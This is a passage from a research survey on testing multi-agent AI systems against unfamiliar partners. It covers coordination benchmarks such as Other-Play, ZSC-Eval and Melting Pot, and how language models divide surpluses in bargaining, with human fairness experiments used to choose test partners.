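Hu and colleagues illustrate their remedy with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever, and they earn 1 point if they choose the same one. If the levers are indistinguishable, the strangers match one time in ten. If one lever is instead worth only 0.9 points, agents trained by self-play avoid it because the other nine are worth more. But two strangers who choose among those nine match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is the only one that both can single out without having met, and they earn 0.9 points if they both choose it.

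Other-Play turns this reasoning into a training method. Write $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ for the team's expected score when the players follow policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest score. Other-Play scrambles the labels that one player sees:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

The set $\Phi$ contains every relabelling $\phi$ that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers with the same reward or two colours in Hanabi. A code like "the fifth colour means discard" stops working when the partner's fifth colour may be any of the five.

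In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed the self-play score. Training the agents to predict which of their cards were playable, without Other-Play, did slightly better in cross-play, with an average of 17.65. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

The researchers then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with similar agents was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

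Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it, earning a shared reward of 20 per delivery. The researchers recorded people playing in pairs and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the recordings. One model served as a practice partner, the other as a stand-in for a human stranger. Self-play agents did much worse with the stand-in than with each other. An agent trained with the practice partner did better with the stand-in, though usually not as well as a "gold standard" agent trained with the stand-in itself.

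A study with 60 people showed the same pattern, but more weakly. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if traffic would go in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The researchers suspect that these adjustments raised the self-play agents' scores. An evaluator can't tell from a joint score which player adjusted, and in a negotiation that is one of the main things to find out.

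### Choosing strangers by the reply they require

Both studies left open which strangers to test with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, object that evaluators often produce test partners with the same methods that produced the training partners, so the supposed strangers are rather familiar. Their toolkit generates candidates by giving each one a taste for particular events in the game:

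$$r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + \phi(s, a)^{\top} w$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary team reward for the players' actions $a$ in situation $s$. The vector $\phi$ (unrelated to the relabellings above) records which events happened, such as someone picking up an onion, and $w$ sets how much the candidate is rewarded or penalised for each one. Keeping $r$ stops candidates from sabotaging the task, and limits on $w$ exclude the strangest habits. Each candidate trains alongside a teammate that receives only $r$, so the teammate learns an approximate best response, the behaviour that yields the most reward with that partner.

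The next step is to choose a varied set from these candidates. Partners that behave differently can still require the same reply, so picking those that behave most differently may not test different skills. Suppose one cook carries onions along the left wall and another along the right, and neither ever serves. Both need a teammate who plates and serves the soup. An agent that has learned only to serve would pass with both, so the evaluator would count one skill twice.

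The same thing happens in the 100-token game, where an offer of 50 tokens satisfies a Nash partner, a Kalai-Smorodinsky partner and a partner who wants equal tokens, even if their arguments differ.

Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses instead of the partners. Let $\theta_i$ list how often each event occurs when the best response to partner $i$ plays with that partner. For a set of $M$ partners, the best-response diversity is the determinant of a table of similarities:

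$$\text{BR-Div} = \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$$

The determinant is the square of the volume that the vectors $\theta_i$ span, so it is zero when two of them point in the same direction. Take just two events, loading onions and serving soup, and scale every vector to length 1. The best response to either onion carrier is to serve, so both vectors are $(0, 1)$:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 0$$

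If a cook who only serves replaces one carrier, the best response to that cook is to load onions, which gives the vector $(1, 0)$, and the determinant rises to 1. Pairing an onion carrier with a partner whose best response mixes the two jobs, with the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$, gives a determinant of 0.36.

The toolkit samples many subsets of candidates, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best one it finds. It then adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners. The determinant is always zero when a set has more partners than there are types of event, so the list of events limits how many partners can count as different. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the game well has to pick the events by hand.

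### Scoring against what was possible

Some partners are simply bad cooks, and even a perfect teammate would earn little with them. ZSC-Eval allows for this by dividing the tested agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with the same partner:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi) = \underset{i}{\text{Aggr}}\ \frac{J(\pi, \pi_i)}{J(\widehat{BR}(\pi_i), \pi_i)}$$

An agent that earns 60 with a partner who allows at most 80 gets 0.75, and one that earns 100 where 200 was possible gets 0.5. "Aggr" stands for a method of averaging across partners. Wang and colleagues use the mean of the middle half of the scores, which makes the result more stable but can hide the failures a bargaining test is meant to find. With eight partners, an agent that scores 0 with two and 1 with the other six gets a perfect 1.

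To check ZSC-Eval, the researchers compared its ranking of five training algorithms with a ranking from games against people. In one kitchen the two rankings were identical, whereas tests with ordinary self-play partners gave a rank correlation of only 0.10. In the other kitchen, ZSC-Eval's correlation was 0.90, the same as that of an imitation model of human players. Five algorithms in two kitchens is a small sample, and with five items a correlation of 0.90 means that two adjacent algorithms have swapped places.

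The researchers also found that the algorithms performed about equally well in two popular kitchen layouts. Even self-play agents did well, because these layouts required so little coordination. Symmetric bargaining games have a similar weakness, because an agent can succeed by always offering half.

### Residents and visitors in Melting Pot

ZSC-Eval covers only games with a shared reward. Melting Pot, a benchmark from DeepMind, also includes games where each player has its own reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) divides every test scenario into a substrate, which is the physical world with its map, objects and rules, and a background population, which is the set of players that the evaluator supplies. Developers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents never meet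 the background population before the test. If the agents then do badly, the likely cause is the unfamiliar players, because the agents could already train in the substrate.

The researchers explain why the mix of players matters with the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare on the road or soon outnumber all the others. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and the test is whether their ways of cooperating still work when a few strangers join. In visitor mode, they are the minority, and researchers often use this mode to check whether a newcomer can observe the local conventions and follow them. A negotiation between two parties has no majority, so neither term strictly applies, but meeting a partner with a settled fairness rule is closer to being a visitor. The Concordia contest later applied this kind of test to language model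 agents.

Another mode fills every seat with copies of one agent to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way. This would expose an agent that argues for whichever principle favours its own seat, because its two copies would make overlapping claims and fail to reach agreement.

The main score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the tested agents, leaving out the background players. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) explain that the total reward of all players wouldn't work across the suite, because it is always zero in zero-sum games. They suggest the background players' average reward and the inequality among them as secondary measures. Their version has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and adds roles so that players in the same game can have different abilities and tastes. One substrate is a version of Bach or Stravinsky with separate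 roles for the fans of each composer.

Leibo and colleagues also report that agents trained to maximise everyone's total reward were often less robust when grouped with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own reward.

### Held-out partners in 2026

Recent work still finds large losses with unfamiliar partners, at least in some games. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model describe varied styles of play and turn each description into program code. It then compared agents trained with these coded partners to agents trained with other kinds of partner. The test used four scripted partners per game that none of the agents had met in training. These partners follow fixed code that the researchers specified without a language model.

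The table gives average team rewards in *Overcooked* over five runs. The last column uses only the reward with the held-out partner with whom the agent did worst in each run.

| Source of the training partners | Training partners | Held-out partners | Worst held-out partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate self-play runs | 133.8 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| Self-play runs and their earlier versions | 157.3 | 40.5 | 0.0 |
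| Partners rewarded for acting differently | 126.1 | 33.8 | 2.3 |
| Partners rewarded for clashing with earlier ones | 313.0 | 86.3 | 11.2 |
| PopGen | 211.7 | 120.9 | 31.2 |

Every method lost a good part of its reward with held-out partners, but not in every game. In a game about gathering food, the self-play group did slightly better with held-out partners (0.81) than with its own (0.78).

PopGen has the highest average with held-out partners in all four games, but in *Overcooked* and one other game its error bars overlap with those of the runner-up, the method that rewards clashes. About 70 per cent of PopGen's total in *Overcooked* comes from one of the four partners, a cook who fills and starts the pot but never serves. PopGen's agent scored 341 with this cook, and the runner-up scored 81. With the two partners who only serve, PopGen's agent scored 53 each time, while the runner-up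 scored 141 and 112. No method scored more than 36 with the fourth partner, who only loads onions. Without a best response for comparison, we can't tell whether all the agents played badly with this partner or whether a higher score was impossible.

Every agent trained with only one or two partner styles failed completely with at least one held-out partner. With three or more styles, the reward with the worst partner was much higher. However, the language model that wrote the partners' code also judged their play, and it found that they behaved as described in about two thirds of the games.

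A good average score also doesn't prove that an agent adapts to its partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent trained with many partners may settle on one safe style that works tolerably with all of them. In a negotiation, always splitting the difference would be such a style. The paper's alternative agent watches its partner, guesses which group of training partners that partner resembles, and switches to a policy made for that group. It matched or beat the single-style agent in six of seven kitchens when both players could see everything. However, the test partners were trained by the same method as the practice partners, with different random preferences, so they were not very unfamiliar by Wang and colleagues' standard.

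### Where bargaining breaks the assumptions

All these *Overcooked* and Hanabi results are based on a single number, the team's score. Stastny and colleagues point out that pure coordination problems need no fairness rule, because the players never have to weigh one person's gain against another's. Bargaining has two payoffs, and every way of combining them into one score favours some fairness rule.

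Suppose the tested agent plays A in the 100-token game, and B will accept any split. The table scores four deals as BR-Prox would, as a fraction of the most A could achieve with this partner. Only the quantity being counted changes.

| A's tokens | A's own points | Total points | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
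| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An agent that sincerely divides by contribution and takes 70 tokens can score anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85, depending on what the evaluator counts. If the evaluator counts A's own points, as Melting Pot's main score would, the agent loses marks for leaving 30 tokens to B. An evaluator who counts the total adopts the utilitarian rule, and one who counts the smaller payoff adopts the egalitarian rule. The first two columns rank the deals in the same order only because tokens are worth more to A. If the tested agent plays B, it earns the most points by taking every token, but that deal also produces the lowest total.

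Adapting can also lower an agent's own payoff in bargaining, whereas a cook who steps aside in the ring-shaped kitchen gets the same reward as the cook who pushes through. If A moves from its contribution claim to B's demand for equal payoffs, A's payoff falls from 140 points to 66.7. Giving in is still the best response to a partner who will never accept less than 66.7 tokens, because the alternative is zero. Measured by its own points, an agent that always yields would therefore score a perfect 1 against a population of such partners. To distinguish it from an agent that concedes only when it has to, the test needs partners who leave some room to bargain.

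Coordination researchers have studied partners who have their own preferences. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a human cook dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with an older method ignores this and adds onions to the pot, which produces mixed soups that match no order and earn nothing. The agent loses nothing by cooking tomatoes, so this apparent clash of norms ends once it notices what the partner is doing. In the token game, A can understand B's rule perfectly and still have good reason to resist it.

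The partner's incentives change too. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their setting, when one designer uses Other-Play the other can do no better than to use it as well. Bargaining offers no such guarantee. Suppose A's designer believes in division by contribution and B's designer in equal payoffs, and each can build a flexible agent or a firm one that never leaves its rule. Assume that two flexible agents settle on 50 tokens each. The payoffs to A and B are then:

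| | B is flexible | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | (100, 50) | (66.7, 66.7) |
| A is firm | (140, 30) | (0, 0) |

If agent A is flexible, agent B's designer gains by making B firm, and A's designer has the same incentive if B is flexible. If both designers make their agents firm, both agents get nothing. Game theorists call this structure Chicken. A benchmark with a fixed partner population omits this incentive, because its partners can't become firmer once their makers learn that the tested agent tends to yield.

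Other-Play does not resolve disagreements between fairness rules, because it works by scrambling labels that make no difference to the payoffs. Swapping one token for another changes nothing, but giving A 70 tokens and giving A 33.3 are different outcomes that no relabelling can exchange. Both sides know which deal is which but disagree about which one is fair.

### What a bargaining test can keep

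The evaluator can still require partners the agent has never practised with, and should produce them by a different method from the one used in training. For a language model, "unseen" has to refer to the partners and not to their rules, since its training text probably describes equal shares and the Nash solution many times. The task is also somewhat broader than strict zero-shot coordination, for which Hu and colleagues assume that the partner was also built to work with strangers and that nobody learns during the game. Bargaining with someone who holds another rule is closer to what they call ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to work out an arbitrary partner's habits as it plays.

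Choosing partners by their best responses also carries over, and would have flagged the three partners who all want the 50-token split as redundant. The best response depends on how much each partner will concede and whose payoff the evaluator counts, so the evaluator has to set both before computing a determinant.

Comparing an agent's score with the attainable maximum is perhaps even more useful here than in the kitchen, because fairness rules differ so much in what they leave for the other side. Suppose the tested agent plays A and gets 66.7 points from a B who insists on equal payoffs. With a B who divides by contribution, it asks for only 50 tokens and gets 100 points. The second score is higher, but the first partner would never have given more than 66.7 points, while the second would have agreed to 70 tokens, worth 140 points. As a share of the attainable maximum, the agent scored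 1.00 with the first partner and 0.71 with the second.

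## How language models divide a surplus among themselves

To tell which partners disagree with the tested agent, an evaluator needs to know the agent's default rule, the fairness rule it follows when not told which to use. The table covers the case where the agent plays A in the 100-token game. It adds A's claim under each possible default to the claim of a partner in seat B, and shows how many tokens over 100 the total is. A dash means there are enough tokens for both claims.

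| A's default rule | B wants equal payoffs | B wants equal tokens | B divides by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs (claims 33.3) | – | – | – |
| Equal tokens (claims 50) | 16.7 | – | – |
| Contribution (claims 70) | 36.7 | 20 | – |
| Utilitarian (claims 100) | 66.7 | 50 | 30 |

An agent that divides by contribution has to accommodate two of these three partners, while an agent that wants equal payoffs doesn't have to accommodate any of them unless it plays B instead.

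An evaluator can ask the model which division is fair, give it choices where the fairness rules favor different divisions, or watch the offers it makes to copies of itself. These methods do not always give the same result.

### Asking for a judgement

Hosseini and Khanna asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest allocation in ten small problems, 100 times per problem, and compared their answers with people's answers to the same problems. In one problem, only one allocation gave everyone the same payoff. About 33 per cent of people proposed it, GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

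The researchers then showed the models a short menu of finished allocations. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet now chose the equal allocation in that problem more than 80 per cent of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never chose equal payoffs from any menu. The models' explanations suggest that constructing an allocation gave different results from choosing one because they often constructed it by handing out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely ends in equal payoffs. A negotiator both constructs offers and judges the other side's, so it might use one rule to propose and another to judge.

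These models mostly maximised the total payoff when they were not prompted to be fair. Their answers also changed when they had a stake in the outcome, though not in a consistent direction. A negotiator always has a stake, so it makes sense to question the model in the role it will have in the negotiation.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) cast each model as one of four pirates dividing ten items. The models answered the same questions as 150 people. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at \$236 and receives items worth \$73, which is more than a quarter of the total (\$59). The pirate could be content if it looks only at its own share, but might still envy another pirate if it compares bundles.

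When three of the models could see every bundle, their written reasoning depended on the question. They discussed proportional shares or envy when asked whether the share was acceptable, and their own payoff when asked whether the pirate wanted to swap. Across all the questions, models matched the answer of the person they were paired with 55 to 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, did so 61 per cent of the time. Unlike people, the models almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense. The study left out rules based on merit or need, so it cannot show whether any model divides by contribution.

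A one-off judgement may also be a poor guide to a long negotiation. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of models predicted human choices. Each pair had one version from before post-training and one from after it. Post-training is the further training that makes a model's answers more acceptable to people. In games with several rounds, the version without post-training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, but in one-shot games the post-trained version was better about four times as often as it was worse. The researchers interpret this as post-training shifting predictions towards what people approve of and away from what they do. They tested predictions about people, not the models' own play, so the result is only a reason to check models' stated judgements against their offers.

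### Choices on which the rules differ

An evaluator learns very little from an even split of \$100, because nearly every fairness rule leads to it. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that separates the rules better, in which the model gives up $x$ dollars out of 100 and the other player receives only $0.25x$. An agent that splits the dollars evenly gives up 50, which leaves the other player with \$12.50. An agent that wants equal payoffs gives up 80, so that both end with \$20. A utilitarian and an egoist both give up nothing, the utilitarian because every transfer reduces the total. To tell these two apart, the evaluator can also run the game with a multiplier of 4, where the utilitarian gives up all \$100 and the egoist still gives up nothing.

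Nobody can refuse in this game, which helps isolate the agent's idea of fairness. In a real negotiation, the agent's offer also depends on what it thinks the partner will accept.

Researchers often summarise such choices with two numbers, one for how much an agent minds being behind ($\alpha$) and one for how much it minds being ahead ($\beta$):

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

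*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the model Gemma's inequality aversion from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. The estimates are $\alpha \approx 0.454$ for aversion to getting less than the other player and $\beta \approx 0.542$ for aversion to getting more. People are usually more averse to getting less.

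The formula gives different divisions in different games, so a high $\beta$ does not simply mean a preference for equality. Suppose an agent with Gemma's numbers divides \$100 and the other side cannot refuse. Beyond half, each extra dollar it keeps adds 1 to its utility but widens the payoff gap by 2, which subtracts $2\beta = 1.08$, so it stops at an even split. As A in the token game, it gains 2 points from an extra token and widens the gap by 3, which subtracts only $3\beta = 1.63$, so it takes all 100 tokens. As B, it gains only 1 point per token, which is less than the same deduction, so it stops at 66.7 tokens, where payoffs are equal. Gemma may not play this way, but an evaluator who had seen only the even split of dollars could not have predicted either token division.

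Models also choose inconsistently. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) handles this by estimating choice error separately from preferences, and puts choices from menus and choices in games on the same scale. In the usual form of such a model, an agent facing $n$ options picks option $j$, which it values at $V_j$, with probability

$$P(j) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\lambda V_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda V_k}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

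Here $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a random lapse, and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. An agent that chooses equal payoffs 70 per cent of the time could have a clear preference but lapse often, or have a mild preference and lapse rarely. To separate these cases, the menus need to vary how much better one option is than another. They also need some options that give the agent more than the other party and some that give it less, since each kind helps estimate only one of the two inequality weights.

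### Agreement is common, good agreement is not

Recent studies of bargaining among language models find few failed negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate the quantity and price of supply contracts when only the buyer knew the state of demand. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two model families negotiate five issues at once, with each side holding a private table of points. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built AgenticPay, a set of 160 trading tasks in which the same model plays buyers and sellers.

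| Study | Talks that ended in a deal | Joint value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | 98.9% | 4.6%, plus 21–34% through delay |
| Li and colleagues | 96.2% | 20.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 91.8–99.4% avoided a timeout | 33–43% |

The figures in the last column measure somewhat different things. Liang and Xu's delay cost depends on how fast they assume value shrinks from round to round, and Liu and colleagues' figure covers only signed contracts.

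Li and colleagues' study is the most informative about what an agreement is worth. One of the five issues was compatible, meaning that both sides wanted the same outcome, but the agents missed it in 76.6 per cent of deals. About one of the 154 deals was Pareto-optimal. The researchers' baseline was the average over all packages that both sides would have accepted, which loses 24.1 per cent of the joint value. The agents lost slightly less than this, but they did no better than the baseline on the compatible issue or on Pareto-optimality.

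An agreement may leave one side worse off than no deal. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did.

AgenticPay scores the quality of a deal separately from whether the agents reached one. The quality term is $Q = 4 r_b r_s$, where $r_b$ and $r_s$ are the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of the largest possible joint surplus. This scaled Nash product reaches 1 only if the parties collect the whole surplus and share it equally. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100 overall, on a scale that also rewards agents for speed and for reaching any deal.

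However, $Q$ is 0.64 both for an 80:20 division of the whole surplus and for an equal division that wastes a fifth of it, so Liu and colleagues' separate plot of the two sides' gains is more informative for finding a default rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum joint surplus in 21.2 per cent of its deals, but only 8.5 per cent of all its deals were both close to the maximum and reasonably balanced, which on the frontier means no more lopsided than about 72:28. Claude's agents therefore usually divided the gains quite unequally when they wasted little.

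The division also varied by provider in Liang and Xu's study. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 for Google's and 70 for Alibaba's Qwen. A 70 per cent buyer share could come from a demanding buyer or a yielding seller, and self-play can't separate the two because the same model supplies both. (Qwen's flagship kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' models, which points to the seller.)

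These shares are not fixed traits either. The patience that the prompt assigned to each side explained 90 per cent of the variation in division that the researchers' design produced. Patience is a source of bargaining power, so fairness probably has nothing to do with much of that variation. Because the shares depend on the prompt, an evaluator has to measure the agent's default division under the same prompt that the agent will have when it meets the partners.

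### Similar totals, different offers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a trading game. Groups of three started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value for every other colour. The models replayed the games with the same starting values, but people and models never played in the same group.

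In the version with three colours, people collected 59 per cent of the available surplus and GPT-4o collected up to 62 per cent. People tended to propose one chip for one chip, while the models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. Many of the models' proposals would have left them worse off, and other models usually accepted. An evaluator who looked only at the total would have missed this generosity, which would matter a great deal against a partner who knew how to exploit it.

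Even the people's one-for-one trades are ambiguous. Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents, another values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If the first player swaps a blue chip for one of the second's green chips, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40. But players couldn't see each other's values, so they could only check that they were trading equal numbers of chips. People also reported about the same mental effort however many colours there were, which the researchers think fits a simple rule of thumb.

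### Is an equal split a rule or a shortcut?

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) argues that an equal split is often a shortcut for language models. In its game, two agents draw on a common pool of resources, such as wood and stone, to complete private projects. Each agent can send up to five messages before they submit their purchases separately. If their combined requests exceed the pool, both get nothing. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and 48.8 per cent of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome.

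That second figure should be compared with the rate for all rounds. Averaged over all the pairings in the paper, about 48 per cent of rounds missed the optimum, or about 38 per cent if we leave out the rounds in which the agents overdrew the pool. Equal splits therefore look worse than other rounds only if they seldom led to overdrawing. The optimum is also the largest joint reward, so two agents who knowingly gave up part of the total to keep their shares equal would count as having failed.

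Better evidence comes from a follow-up experiment in which the researchers showed Qwen and GPT-5 mini each other's projects before the talks began. Suboptimal equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds. Agents committed to equal quantities would have kept splitting equally, so the drop counts against equal quantities as a firm rule and suggests that most of these splits were a response to missing information. The experiment doesn't rule out a commitment to equal payoffs, because the same amount of wood can bring two projects very different rewards, and agents with that commitment might also have changed course once they saw both projects.

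The token game could separate these possibilities. Let $v$ be the value of a token to A, keep its value to B at 1, and tell both agents the numbers. Equal payoffs then gives A

$$t = \frac{100}{1 + v}$$

tokens, which is 50 when $v = 1$, 40 when $v = 1.5$ and 20 when $v = 4$. An agent with this rule should follow the curve in both seats. An agent that believes in equal tokens should stay at 50 throughout, even where a different split would earn it more. If the agent splits evenly only while the values are hidden, the even split was probably a shortcut.

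*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) offers some evidence of another pattern. It varied how far apart two agents' valuations were in a game where both agents' actions affect a common price. The agents acted alike while the gap was small, then switched abruptly to whatever gave each of them the highest payoff. A rule of equal payoffs would predict a gradual change, and a rule of equal tokens would predict none. The abrupt switch suggests that the agents kept to equality only while it was convenient and dropped it once it lowered their payoffs too much.

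Varying how much a model can write before it answers is another check. If models split equally simply because it takes the least effort, they should do so more often when their answers are shorter. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports the opposite for models that allocate resources among others. When the prompt limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence, its allocations became more utilitarian: its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose.

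Opening offers are better evidence than final splits. In Yao and colleagues' games, agents sometimes told the other side what to take, typically in their first message. Claude accepted 44 per cent of these proposals and GPT-5 mini 21 per cent. Some final splits therefore reflect who spoke first, so the evaluator should let each side open equally often.

### What a low impasse rate leaves open

If talks fail only when the two sides' rules lead to overlapping claims, the impasse rate is a product:

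$$P(\text{impasse}) = P(\text{overlap}) \times P(\text{impasse} \mid \text{overlap})$$

A test of norm accommodation is meant to measure the second factor, how often negotiations fail when the agents' claims overlap. Self-play measures only the product of the two factors, and two copies of an agent with the same rule will rarely make overlapping claims. The 1.1 per cent failure rate in Liang and Xu's study could come from agents whose claims overlap in every negotiation and who nearly always give way, or from stubborn agents whose claims overlap in 2 per cent of negotiations and who then fail 55 per cent of the time. If they behave the same way with a partner whose rule always clashes with theirs, the yielding agents will still fail in 1.1 per cent of negotiations, and the stubborn ones will fail in 55 per cent.

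Self-play can also make an agent seem to understand its partner better than it does. Li and colleagues gave a model finished transcripts and asked it to name one negotiator's top priority. On the same transcripts, it was right 66.6 per cent of the time when its own point table matched that negotiator's and 51.6 per cent when its table was the reverse. The model was partly projecting its own preferences. The experiment tested priorities and used only one model as reader, but an agent that projected its fairness rule in the same way would seem perceptive when paired with a copy of itself and would misjudge partners who hold different rules.

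More frequent failures in self-play would not be conclusive either, because agents can fail without disagreeing about what is fair. In Yao and colleagues' study, agents overdrew the pool in 15.7 per cent of rounds, and the study's automated judge found that in 41.7 per cent of those rounds an agent had abandoned a plan the two had already agreed.

Pairing an agent with another company's model instead of a copy of itself is also not a sufficient test, because the two models may hold the same fairness rule. In the games with the sharpest conflict of interest, Claude and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8 per cent of the best joint reward, compared with 63.7 per cent for two Claudes and 68.2 per cent for two GPT-5 minis. However, nobody had established that Claude and GPT-5 mini held different fairness rules.

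## Choosing the partners and keeping them to their rules

The safer way to get partners who disagree about fairness is to build them, give each one a rule, and check that it follows the rule. Experiments on people help with choosing the rules, because an agent that negotiates for someone will mostly deal with people or agents that people have instructed.

### Rules that people bring to the table

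Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, studied a game very similar to the 100-token one. Two people at separate terminals exchanged messages and offers about how to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of a prize, which was \$20 for one player and \$5 for the other. If they did not agree, both got nothing. An even split was worth \$10 on average to the first player and \$2.50 to the second. The \$5 player needed 80 tickets for both to have the same expected winnings, \$4 each.

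The researchers varied which players knew both prizes and whether the players knew what the other side knew. According to Crawford's lecture slides, *Behavioural Economics* (2013), agreements clustered around 50 tickets each when the \$5 player did not know the other prize, but moved more than halfway towards equal winnings when that player knew both. *Nash Bargaining*, another set of slides, gives the share of talks that failed.

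| Who knew both prizes | Players knew what the other side knew | Players did not know this |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the \$20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the \$5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Crawford concludes from this and two related experiments that talks failed most often when both players knew enough to apply more than one rule, or when they were unsure what the other side knew. This table only weakly supports the first claim. When each player knew what information the other had, talks failed 17 per cent of the time if both knew both prizes and 14 per cent if neither did. Being unsure what the other side knew raised the failure rate only when the \$5 player knew both prizes and so had a reason to ask for more than half. An evaluator who wants failures to come from the rules should therefore give both agents the same facts and tell each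 that the other has them.

In one of the related experiments, the prizes were chips that players could later exchange for money in private. Players who knew the size of each other's chip prizes, but not what the chips were worth, still agreed on roughly 50 tickets each. Agreements moved towards equal winnings only when players knew the money values. People were trying to equalise money, and the number of chips, which had no meaning outside the laboratory, had little effect on them. If the token game's prompt mentions only "points", a demand for equal points may seem arbitrary to the tested agent, so the evaluator might describe the payoffs as dollars earned for each agent's owner.

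*Focality and Equality Efficiency Tradeoffs in Bargaining* describes equal money earnings as a powerful focal point, meaning an outcome that people settle on because it stands out, and notes that equal earnings also gave the largest total in nearly all the earlier experiments. In the lottery, however, moving from an even split of the tickets to equal winnings cuts the expected total from \$12.50 to \$8, and people still moved in that direction. The population should therefore include a partner who wants equal payoffs and one who wants equal tokens.

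Nobody had produced the lottery tickets, so these experiments could not show how people weigh contribution. Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl tested this in 2005 with an experiment in which people had earned claims to a pot that turned out too small to cover them. The claims were not binding, but they affected opening offers, concessions and how often talks broke down. In a 2007 experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, people invested money at rates of return they had not chosen and then proposed how to divide the proceeds. The researchers estimated how common three ideals were: equal shares, shares that match what each person's investment earned, and shares that match how much each person invested.

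The last two ideals both divide by contribution, but they can conflict. Suppose A and B worked equally long, and A produced 70 of the 100 tokens only because it had the better machine. Division by output gives A 70 tokens, but division by effort gives it 50. The evaluator has to say which version the partner holds, or write the story so that both give the same split, for example by giving both agents the same machine and letting A work longer.

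This leaves three rules for the basic population: equal payoffs, equal tokens and contribution by output. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky partners would add no best-response diversity, because they too ask for 50 tokens. A utilitarian partner is a poor choice because it leaves the tested agent nothing in one seat and everything in the other, so the agent never gains by conceding.

### Sincere rules and convenient ones

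The fairness rule people hold can depend on which side they are on. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a study in which one person had worked 7 hours for \$25 and another had worked 10 hours. Participants who imagined themselves as the 10-hour worker thought they deserved \$35.24 on average, while those who imagined themselves as the 7-hour worker thought \$30.29 was fair for the other person. The first figure is very close to the \$35.71 that pay in proportion to hours would give. The second is almost exactly halfway between \$35.71 and equal pay of \$25. The averages don't show whether individuals compromised or some favored equal pay and others proportional pay, but pay by contribution clearly appealed more to those who stood to gain from it.

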